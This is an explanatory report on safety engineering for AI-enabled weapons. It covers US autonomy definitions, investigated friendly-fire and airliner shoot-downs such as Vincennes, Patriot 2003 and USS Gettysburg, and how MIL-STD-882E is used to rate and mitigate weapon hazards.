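# Safety engineering for AI-enabled weapons: how they fail, which safeguards exist and how well they work

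## What AI does in a weapon and what counts as a failure

An AI-enabled weapon uses software, usually trained on data, to help find, recognise or strike a target. These weapons include loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target), air-defence systems that shoot down aircraft and missiles, and command software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. Safety engineering for these weapons tries to prevent unintended harm to people and objects. It borrows most of its methods from system safety, an older discipline that looks for dangerous conditions in a design before they cause an accident.

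Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nearly all of these drones still need a radio link to a human pilot, and a single strike can occupy three to six people, which is a large part of why armies want software to do more of the work. The Pentagon plans to start initial operation of a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

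### The example battery

The later arguments use the example of an invented air-defence battery, which guards an airbase with a radar, a crew and interceptor missiles. Its computer keeps a track for every object in the sky around the base, which is a running estimate of the object's position and movement. A classifier, software that assigns each object to a category, flags the tracks that look hostile. The figures below are also invented.

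| Feature of the example battery | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Tracks on a busy day | 1,000 |
| Hostile tracks among them | 10 |
| Share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags | 99% |
| Share of all other tracks that the classifier flags | 0.5% |
| Distance at which the radar first detects attackers | 20 km |
| Speed of the attackers | 300 m/s |
| Speed of the interceptors | 600 m/s |
| Minimum distance from the base for an intercept | 5 km |
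| Batteries running the same software | 100 |

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from detection to impact. Its six steps are detect, track, classify, identify, decide and fire. A seventh step, assess, checks the result.

The battery's radar detects objects by sending out pulses, and software separates the echoes of real objects from those of rain, hills and the sea. A drone uses a camera instead, and a neural network commonly picks out vehicles or people in the video. Tracking joins successive detections of one object into a path and predicts where the object will be next. Much of this relies on statistical methods that predate modern AI. AI helps more when a system has to combine many different kinds of sources. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, data from acoustic sensors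 and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to CSIS. If the software attaches a detection to the wrong track, the error carries through to every later step.

Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, such as a fighter, an airliner, a drone or a bird. Trained neural networks have changed this step more than any other, and CSIS describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. Identification determines whose object it is, because a classifier can correctly recognise a fighter without showing which air force is flying it. The battery therefore also relies on flight plans, agreed air corridors and IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which friendly craft identify themselves. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because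 a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The exchange doesn't need AI, though software may combine its result with other evidence.

The next step is to decide whether to attack, in what order and with which weapon. In an air-defence battery, software ranks the threats and matches interceptors to them. Targeting software, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, does similar work on a far larger scale. It combines intelligence and proposes, ranks or assigns targets. CSIS argues that such software should itself count as a weapon.

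Firing covers the timing of the launch and the guidance of the munition afterwards. The Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. A human flew the earlier versions for most of the route, but they could keep pursuing a selected target after the radio link failed, when the operator could no longer call off the attack.

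Assessment establishes whether the target is destroyed and whether to fire again. If the assessment is wrong, the battery may waste a second interceptor on wreckage or hold one back from a target that is still flying. In the recent war in Iran, according to Just Security, AI automated or advised on parts of the process before and after the shot.

### Three arrangements for human control

Commentators say a human is "in the loop" when a person approves each attack. The human is "on the loop" when the system attacks by itself unless a person vetoes the attack, and "out of the loop" when nobody intervenes once the weapon is active.

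US policy draws its main distinction differently. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the example battery is an autonomous weapon system whenever it may fire without waiting for approval, even if its crew watches every track. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, instead separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones. It also notes that states have no agreed international definition, so two people arguing about "autonomous weapons" may well mean different machines.

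Approval of each attack corresponds to the Directive's "semi-autonomous" category. Such a weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though software may still search for, track, identify and rank targets and guide the weapon to them. A specific group could be one formation of tanks, but not enemy tanks in general. Just Security describes a case where this rule is hard to apply: a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Directive does not settle whether the original approval still covers each tank that the swarm then finds nearby.

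A veto suits defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. The Directive allows this use, and exempts supervised defence of staffed bases against incoming equipment from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. However, operators of a supervised system must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A system with a stop button does not meet this condition if the veto comes after the missile has hit.

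Weapons that can attack without human intervention predate the current wave of AI. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find, attack and destroy radar transmitters without further human input. Russia began using a newer loitering munition, the V2U, in February 2025, and Just Security relays reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a weapon and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". How independently the V2U operates in combat remains uncertain.

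The same weapon can operate under different degrees of human control. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that the drone had attacked there autonomously, which the maker disputes. Just Security, which recounts both cases, concludes that autonomy depends on the choice to let a weapon act alone as well as on its technical capacity to do so. A safety assessor should therefore examine every mode the equipment permits, including those that current orders forbid, because changing an order is much faster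 than changing a design.

US policy prohibits none of the three arrangements. Before the 2023 edition, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy banned nothing and never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise, does not use the phrase either. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, people can exercise that judgment beforehand, when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon, and need not control it manually.

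### Hazards, mishaps and wrong engagements

The US Department of Defense's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, a mishap as the harmful event, and a causal factor as whatever triggers the hazard. Suppose that the example battery's classifier learned from data containing no crop-dusting aircraft, and that the battery is allowed to fire without approval. The gap in the data is a causal factor. The hazard is that the battery can label a harmless aircraft "hostile" and fire on it. The mishap is an interceptor hitting a crop duster.

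Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how likely it is. It is usually written as a code that pairs one severity category with one probability level, according to a briefing on the standard from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an industry body. The standard allows some risk to remain. It defines acceptable risk as the risk that the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation, so a named official has to make that judgment.

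A false alarm occurs when the classifier takes a harmless object for a threat, and a miss occurs when it takes a threat for something harmless. Neither error is a mishap in itself. The IFF check or the operator may catch a false alarm before it does damage, and another sensor may pick up an attacker that the classifier missed. Designers can usually trade one error against the other by adjusting how readily the classifier flags a track as a threat, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety.

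An unintended engagement is an attack on something that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Directive also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It defines failure more broadly, including malfunctions and coding errors as well as human error, confusing displays, enemy jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A battery can therefore fail even when every component works as built.

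AI makes that sort of failure more likely. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a supplement to the standard, lists safety problems particular to autonomous systems. These problems can all occur without any component breaking, and they include the consequences of software that keeps learning, the unpredictable behaviour of complex and tightly connected systems, misplaced trust between people and machines, and unintended harm caused by a system while completing its mission.

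### Safety, legality and effectiveness

The 2021 guide defines safety as freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people, make them ill, or damage property or the environment. Taken literally, this definition would make every working weapon unsafe. The Directive's glossary avoids the problem by referring to *unintended* death, injury and damage in its entry on weapon safety rules. Safety in this field therefore concerns unintended harm.

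Whether a weapon is safe is a separate question from whether its use is legal. A commander who deliberately aims a missile at a civilian home commits a crime, however reliable the missile is. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft after a reasonable mistake, that is a safety disaster, but the crew may have broken no law. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three US procedures. A legal review determines whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, the Directive's review checks whether it meets policy requirements, and testing establishes what it can and cannot do. The three draw on much of the same evidence, but passing one does not imply passing the others.

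In September 2023 the Pentagon amended Standard 882E to include civilian harm, as Hales (2023) describes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The new definition covers death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations. It doesn't require the harm to be accidental, so it includes some harm that a commander foresaw and the law permitted. The plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power.

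Effectiveness is whether the weapon does its job. A battery that never fires will never shoot down an airliner, but it will also let every attacker reach the people on the base. Under the Directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and does not mean refusing to engage. Any claim that a safeguard works therefore has to cover both the wrong engagements it prevents and the real attackers it lets through or delays the crew in stopping.

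### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

The highest severity category in Standard 882E is "catastrophic". According to the NDIA briefing, it covers any mishap that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of more than $10 million. An interceptor that kills a single friendly pilot therefore falls into this category.

In wider debates about AI, "catastrophic" means something much larger, such as mass casualties or a war that no government wanted. The engineering scale doesn't distinguish the two senses because its top category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one person gets the same severity grade as one that kills ten thousand. If a software fault in the example battery leads one crew to shoot down one friendly aircraft, the result is catastrophic in the engineering sense. The wider sense may also apply if the same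 fault, which is present in a hundred batteries, occurs at many of them on the same night or brings down another country's airliner during a crisis.

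## What investigated shoot-downs show

A safety engineer judging the example battery can start with past cases in which weapons hit the wrong aircraft. For each case, the engineer asks what the sensors showed, what the software reported and what the crew believed, then which safeguard should have stopped the shot and why it failed. Three American cases have enough published detail for this analysis. A cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and another cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024. Like the example battery, all three involved a radar, tracking software, IFF and a crew with very little time to decide.

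### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers track aircraft by radar, display them to the crew and control the ship's missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, witness testimony and logs (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*).

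The radar picked up the Airbus at 47 nautical miles (87 km), just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft share. According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily until a missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and the system recorded only a civilian IFF code from it. The missile hit about seven minutes after the radar detected the aircraft.

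The Aegis software got none of this wrong, but it left the most important question, what type of aircraft it was tracking, to people. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that no one had ever claimed Aegis could identify aircraft types. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

About three minutes after take-off, the crew member responsible for identification saw a military IFF code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty traced the code to the area from which the equipment accepted replies. Selecting a track placed this area over the aircraft, but the area did not then follow the aircraft. The operator left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military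 aircraft parked at the airfield. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the ship's large display.

In the last minute another crew member, the tactical information coordinator, repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit the attack they expect. Fogarty also considered that the coordinator may simply have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his screen.

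Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy, gives a different explanation. In his account, the airliner's track first had the number 4474. The computers then switched it to 4131, which another ship was using for the same aircraft, and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty had ruled out a track mix-up because no two aircraft shared a number on the data link at the same time. That doesn't exclude Cox's version, in which two aircraft had the same number at different times. Fogarty's own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 when it was already assigned to a faster aircraft 110 nautical miles away. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, used the inquiry's unclassified data to explore the same possibility, but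 the cause of the false reports remains disputed.

Several safeguards could have stopped the shot:

- **The civilian IFF code** was not decisive, because military aircraft can send it too.
- **Radio warnings** went out about ten times, but none on the air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought that the busy pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequency. The wording also failed to make clear which aircraft the ship meant.
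- **The airline timetable** listed the flight, but it left 27 minutes late. Cox adds that a sailor who checked the timetable missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the two airports were in different time zones.
- **A crew member's objection** reached the captain, who raised a hand to acknowledge the words "possible commercial aircraft". Nobody followed it up.
- **A nearby frigate**, USS Sides, had the same aircraft on radar, and its captain judged it to be harmless. According to Cox, he assumed that Vincennes had the better picture and didn't pass on his assessment.

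The display design made it harder for the captain to check reports that the aircraft was descending, because the large screens he used could not show altitude in real time. His air-defence adviser had the altitude on a console directly in front of him but relayed the reports without looking at it. Crowe recommended that the Navy study a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

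The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that the captain had acted prudently given what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. For the example battery, that finding supports showing the recorded altitude and its trend directly to whoever decides to fire, so that a spoken report is never the only source.

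### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's computers had the correct data, but the crew misreported it. In the 2003 case in Iraq, the error began in the software.

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air and missile defence system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined how it performed during the invasion of Iraq. About 60 Patriot batteries took part and engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

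*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the programme had dealt with human operators, reports that Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In both cases the radar had detected a real object. Operational tests had already revealed this tendency to misclassify, but developers did not fully correct it in later software, and information about it never reached crew training.

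The crews largely believed the system's output. Patriot ran in a mostly automatic mode, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Even on a busy day, the example battery has only 99 other tracks for each hostile one. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to affect one eventually.

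The board identified three shortfalls. The first was in identification friend or foe (IFF), where Mode IV, the military mode then in use, "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The second was the lack of a shared air picture. A battery should have been able to check a doubtful track against data from radar aircraft and Aegis ships, but the communication links and methods for matching tracks between systems were inadequate. Some batteries were poorly connected even to their own battalion headquarters. The third was that Patriot's operating philosophy, including its automatic mode, displays and software, was poorly suited to the conditions.

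These findings explain why the safeguards were generally weak, but they do not establish why each shot went ahead. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine the causes, and its full report is classified. It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, improving data sharing and giving operators more control over major actions. Giving operators more control has a drawback, because the same automatic mode had helped to stop nine missiles. But the board expected future wars to require defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, which makes a mode designed only for missiles hard to justify.

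Hawley reports that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a figure based on 11 engagements by US units, two of which were the shoot-downs. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent, assuming that every engagement had the same independent chance of error. Measured per flight, the rate is about one in 20,000, or two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, although many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot. The rate per engagement is the one to use in judging whether a given shot is likely to be wrong, while the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot who wants to know the danger of flying.

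### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

IFF and data links failed again in December 2024, this time aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg. The cruiser ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had been under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles launched from Yemen. Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned to land. The crew of one jet ejected just before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

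The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later, in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's findings on the equipment. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and did not restore it until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The IFF display intermittently showed old returns, failed to show replies in the current military mode, or failed to match its information with that of another tracking network. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft automatically share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks and, according to Air Force Times, had failed for about three hours that evening.

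Less is known about the output of the ship's software. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Before the Navy published its findings, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* argued that IFF replies, position messages and electronic-warfare reports had become stuck in the ship's command software, and that nobody had told the crew about the faults. Its writer, Kevin Eyer, is a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, and he relied partly on unnamed informants. The published findings support his account of failing IFF and data links, but his more detailed claims about the software remain one expert's opinion.

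The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. It had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those it had been fighting. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

An operator needs that missing information to interpret the lack of a reply from an aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF system fails to show a reply from one friendly aircraft in ten and never shows a valid reply from an enemy. Silence is then ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If the display has stopped showing replies altogether, silence is equally likely from either. An operator who is unaware of the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

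Eyer says an interlock, which blocks an action until stated conditions are met, should have prevented the launch. The ship automatically sends an IFF challenge before firing, and the missile system will not fire at a target that returns a valid military reply. But if faulty software loses a friendly aircraft's reply, the interlock allows the launch, just as it would if the aircraft had never answered. For the example battery, the engineer would therefore want to know whether the interlock can distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working", and what it does in each case.

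People with better information also failed to stop the shot. Eyer writes that someone aboard the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The two launches came so close together that an immediate order could at best have prevented the second. The delay was still dangerous because the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, though it did not fire on it.

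Accounts of the incident emphasize different causes. The investigators blamed the commanding officer most heavily and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the IFF or data-link faults. Joint training was certainly limited, since Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the Navy also told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies, which suggests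 that it did not regard the software as a minor factor. The spending doesn't show that the repaired system would have stopped the shot.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Each fault may have seemed tolerable while the other safeguards worked. By that night, both the data link and IFF were unreliable, and the crew was relying on IFF to make up for the data link.

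### A pilot's error and a missed drone

Wrong engagements can happen without an automated air-defence system. In March 2026 a human pilot reportedly shot down three US F-15E fighters in Kuwait. If that account is right, requiring a human to make the launch decision would not by itself have prevented the losses.

Failing to engage a real threat, which this report calls a miss, can also kill people. In January 2024 a hostile drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, after the defenders reportedly mistook it for a friendly drone. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an incoming missile because of a software clock error. A change that only made the example battery slower to fire would reduce the risk of a mistaken shoot-down like the one by the Vincennes, but increase the risk of a miss like the one at Tower 22.

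Press accounts of both cases deserve caution, because even official first accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements about Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, but it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

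### Causes compared

The investigated cases don't support a simple rule about whether to trust the machine or the crew. The Vincennes would probably have acted more safely if its captain had looked at the recorded data. The Patriot crews needed to question their system's output. On the Gettysburg, neither the displays nor the crew's assumptions were reliable, so the missing information had to come from another source.

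In each case, though, someone already knew about a weakness that later mattered. Exercises had exposed Patriot's IFF problem, tests had exposed its misclassifications, and Gettysburg's data link had been failing for weeks. The Navy had also been warned about its dealings with civilian aircraft before Vincennes fired. The Fogarty report records that on 8 June 1988 another US warship, USS Halyburton, repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and immediately came close to hitting another airliner. Aviation officials in Dubai protested and the American embassy apologised, but a month later US ships in the Gulf still lacked good information about civilian traffic.

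For the example battery, the fault log and test reports are therefore as important as the design documents. The engineer should check whether the people on watch have been told about known faults and whether anyone has assessed those faults in combination.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Where the error arose | Why safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner was a descending F-14 | The crew matched a stray military IFF code to the airliner and passed on false altitude reports | The civilian code was inconclusive, the main display lacked altitude, and a nearby ship did not share its doubts |
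| Patriot, 2003 | Two friendly jets were incoming missiles | The system misclassified the tracks | IFF worked poorly, batteries lacked shared data, and crews had learned to trust a mostly automatic system |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Returning fighters were cruise missiles | Radar, IFF and data-link gaps left the jets "unknown", and the crew expected an attack | The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, and warnings from others had no effect |
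| Kuwait, 2026 | Friendly fighters were hostile | Reportedly, a human pilot's mistake | Unclear from press reports |
| Tower 22, 2024 | A hostile drone was friendly | Reportedly, a mistaken identification | Unclear from press reports |

### Limits of the accident record

Engineers cannot calculate how often a weapon engages the wrong target from a list of accidents. They also need to know how many times it could have done so, and armed forces mostly do not publish uneventful engagements or near misses. The public learned about the second and third jets that the Gettysburg targeted because investigators were already examining the loss of the first. TWZ reports that more than 30 US warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces. These figures don't measure how often a crew nearly fired at a friendly aircraft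 and held back.

The lack of uneventful cases also makes it harder to tell causes from background conditions. IFF had been failing on Gettysburg for some time without a shoot-down. To measure how much the fault raised the risk, an engineer would have to compare the night of the shoot-down with nights when IFF was equally bad and nobody fired, and with nights when it worked. Investigators start from a known bad outcome, which makes the warnings that preceded it look clearer than they did at the time. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Cox notes that the first public version of Fogarty's report left out Vincennes's entry into Iranian waters, and many of the Gettysburg report's conclusions are withheld.

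These shoot-downs are even weaker evidence about machine-learned systems. The weapons involved ran mostly on conventional software, in which engineers write the rules and can trace a wrong result back through them. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and may make errors in cases that no programmer chose. We therefore cannot tell from these accidents how often the example battery's classifier would mistake an airliner for an attacker, or whether it would make fewer such mistakes than Patriot did. The accidents are more relevant to the equipment and people around the classifier. A better classifier would not by itself restore a lost IFF reply, and a new watch would still need to know which displays had stopped working.

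## How to find the hazards in a design

In a hazard analysis, engineers search a weapon's drawings, software and operating plans for hazards before an accident reveals them, while changes are still fairly cheap. US weapon programmes do this under Military Standard 882E. A programme plans its approach, identifies the hazards, rates the risk of each, chooses fixes, applies them and checks that they work. An official then accepts whatever risk remains, and the programme repeats the process as the system changes in service. The programme records every hazard in a tracking log that both the contractor and the government can read.

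The Department of Defense lists the individual analyses as separate tasks. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. One task covers hazards that arise between connected systems. For the example battery, it would include the links to radar aircraft and neighbouring units, which were a weak point of the Patriot batteries in 2003.

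No new edition had replaced the 2012 standard by mid-2026. The current version is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and a May 2026 supplement (Department of the Air Force, 2026) is still based on it. Under Change 1, programmes write requirements for limiting civilian harm into their specifications and pass them on to subcontractors, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend either a new edition, 882F, or a civilian standard in its place. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page calls further development of the discipline imperative, partly because of AI. The risk tables below come from the 2012 text.

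### Rating the risk

The standard has four severity categories. The highest, "catastrophic", starts at a single death. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers an injury that causes at least one lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000, and "negligible" covers anything less severe. A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability.

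| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

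A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. A mishap that could kill someone therefore rates at least medium risk unless the designers eliminate the hazard.

The numerical ranges are an example from an appendix, and their meaning depends on the unit the programme uses. Suppose, with further invented figures, that the battery tracks 200 friendly aircraft on a busy day and would fire at one of them once in 500 such days. The probability per busy day is 1 in 500, which is "occasional", so the risk is rated high. If the programme counts per friendly aircraft instead, the probability is 1 in 100,000, which is "remote", and the risk is rated only serious. The battery is equally dangerous either way, but a less senior official may accept the lower-rated risk. Across all 100 batteries, the same rate would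 mean one such shot every five busy days. Programmes may also count by missile firings, flight hours, years of service or other units, as long as they document their definitions, so an assessor should check the unit before the number.

### Accepting the risk

The standard leaves it to the Pentagon's acquisition rules to set which official may accept a risk. In 2012, those rules allowed only the service's senior acquisition executive to accept high risks, and only the executive in charge of a group of programmes to accept serious risks. The programme manager could accept medium and low risks. For high and serious risks, a user representative equal in rank to the accepting official must also formally agree.

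An official has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard, and one system may need several such decisions, for instance one for a test firing and another for fielding. If mishap reports or user feedback later reveal a higher risk, the responsible official has to accept the revised risk. News of a fleet-wide IFF fault, like the one that affected the Gettysburg, should prompt a new decision.

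The users of the example battery are the air-defence command and its crews. This arrangement doesn't guarantee a say to the friendly pilots and airline passengers the battery might hit, so an assessor may want to involve the air force and the civil aviation authority too.

### The order of preference for fixes

The standard ranks fixes by how well they generally work. A programme should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the hazard of firing at a friendly aircraft, the battery's designers might consider the following:

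1. Design the hazard out. Interceptors with too short a range to reach the friendly air corridors could not hit anything flying there.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe. The designers could remove automatic firing against aircraft and keep it for missiles.
3. Add an engineered safety feature. An interlock could block any launch into a corridor while friendly aircraft are using it.
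4. Add a warning device. An alarm could tell the crew that the IFF equipment has stopped working.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Crews could practise checking an aircraft's altitude before they fire.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone when a mishap would be catastrophic or critical. The Navy's public summary of the Gettysburg shoot-down emphasised joint training, which is the weakest kind of fix by this ranking, although the Navy also paid for changes to the Aegis system.

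The better fixes can reduce a weapon's effectiveness more than the weaker ones do. Short-range interceptors would also leave the corridors open to attackers, so the base might need another weapon to cover them. The ranking doesn't determine how much mitigation a given risk needs. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, similarly argues that 882E does little to define specific mitigations for each level of risk.

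### Why software gets a control category

Engineers can estimate how often a launcher's motor will fail because they have run many similar motors until they broke. Software does not wear out; its faults are present from the start and cause errors whenever the right conditions arise. Programmers also usually write it for one application, so there is no history of identical items to count. Under the standard, the failure probability of a single software function therefore cannot be based on historical data, and engineers instead use the degree of control that the software has over the hardware.

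| Control category | What the software does | Example | Criticality index if a mishap would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | Automatic fire, with no time for a veto | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | Automatic fire, with time for a veto | 1 |
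| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The crew approves each shot and has independent evidence of identity | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | A summary of past air traffic | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in safety | The crew's meal schedule | 5 |

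The criticality index determines how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 drops the analysis of design too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing.

The category names in this table can mislead. Software that fires by itself but leaves time for a veto is "semi-autonomous" here, but Directive 3000.09 would class a battery using that software as an autonomous weapon system.

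The table also gives programmes a reason to claim that a human is in charge. If the crew must approve every shot, the index may change from 1 to the less demanding 2, which does not require the programme to analyse the code. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that an approval button does not meet that condition if the crew's only evidence is the label the software has put on the track.

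A programme that skips the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Code that nobody has analysed can therefore reach the field if an authorised official accepts the risk.

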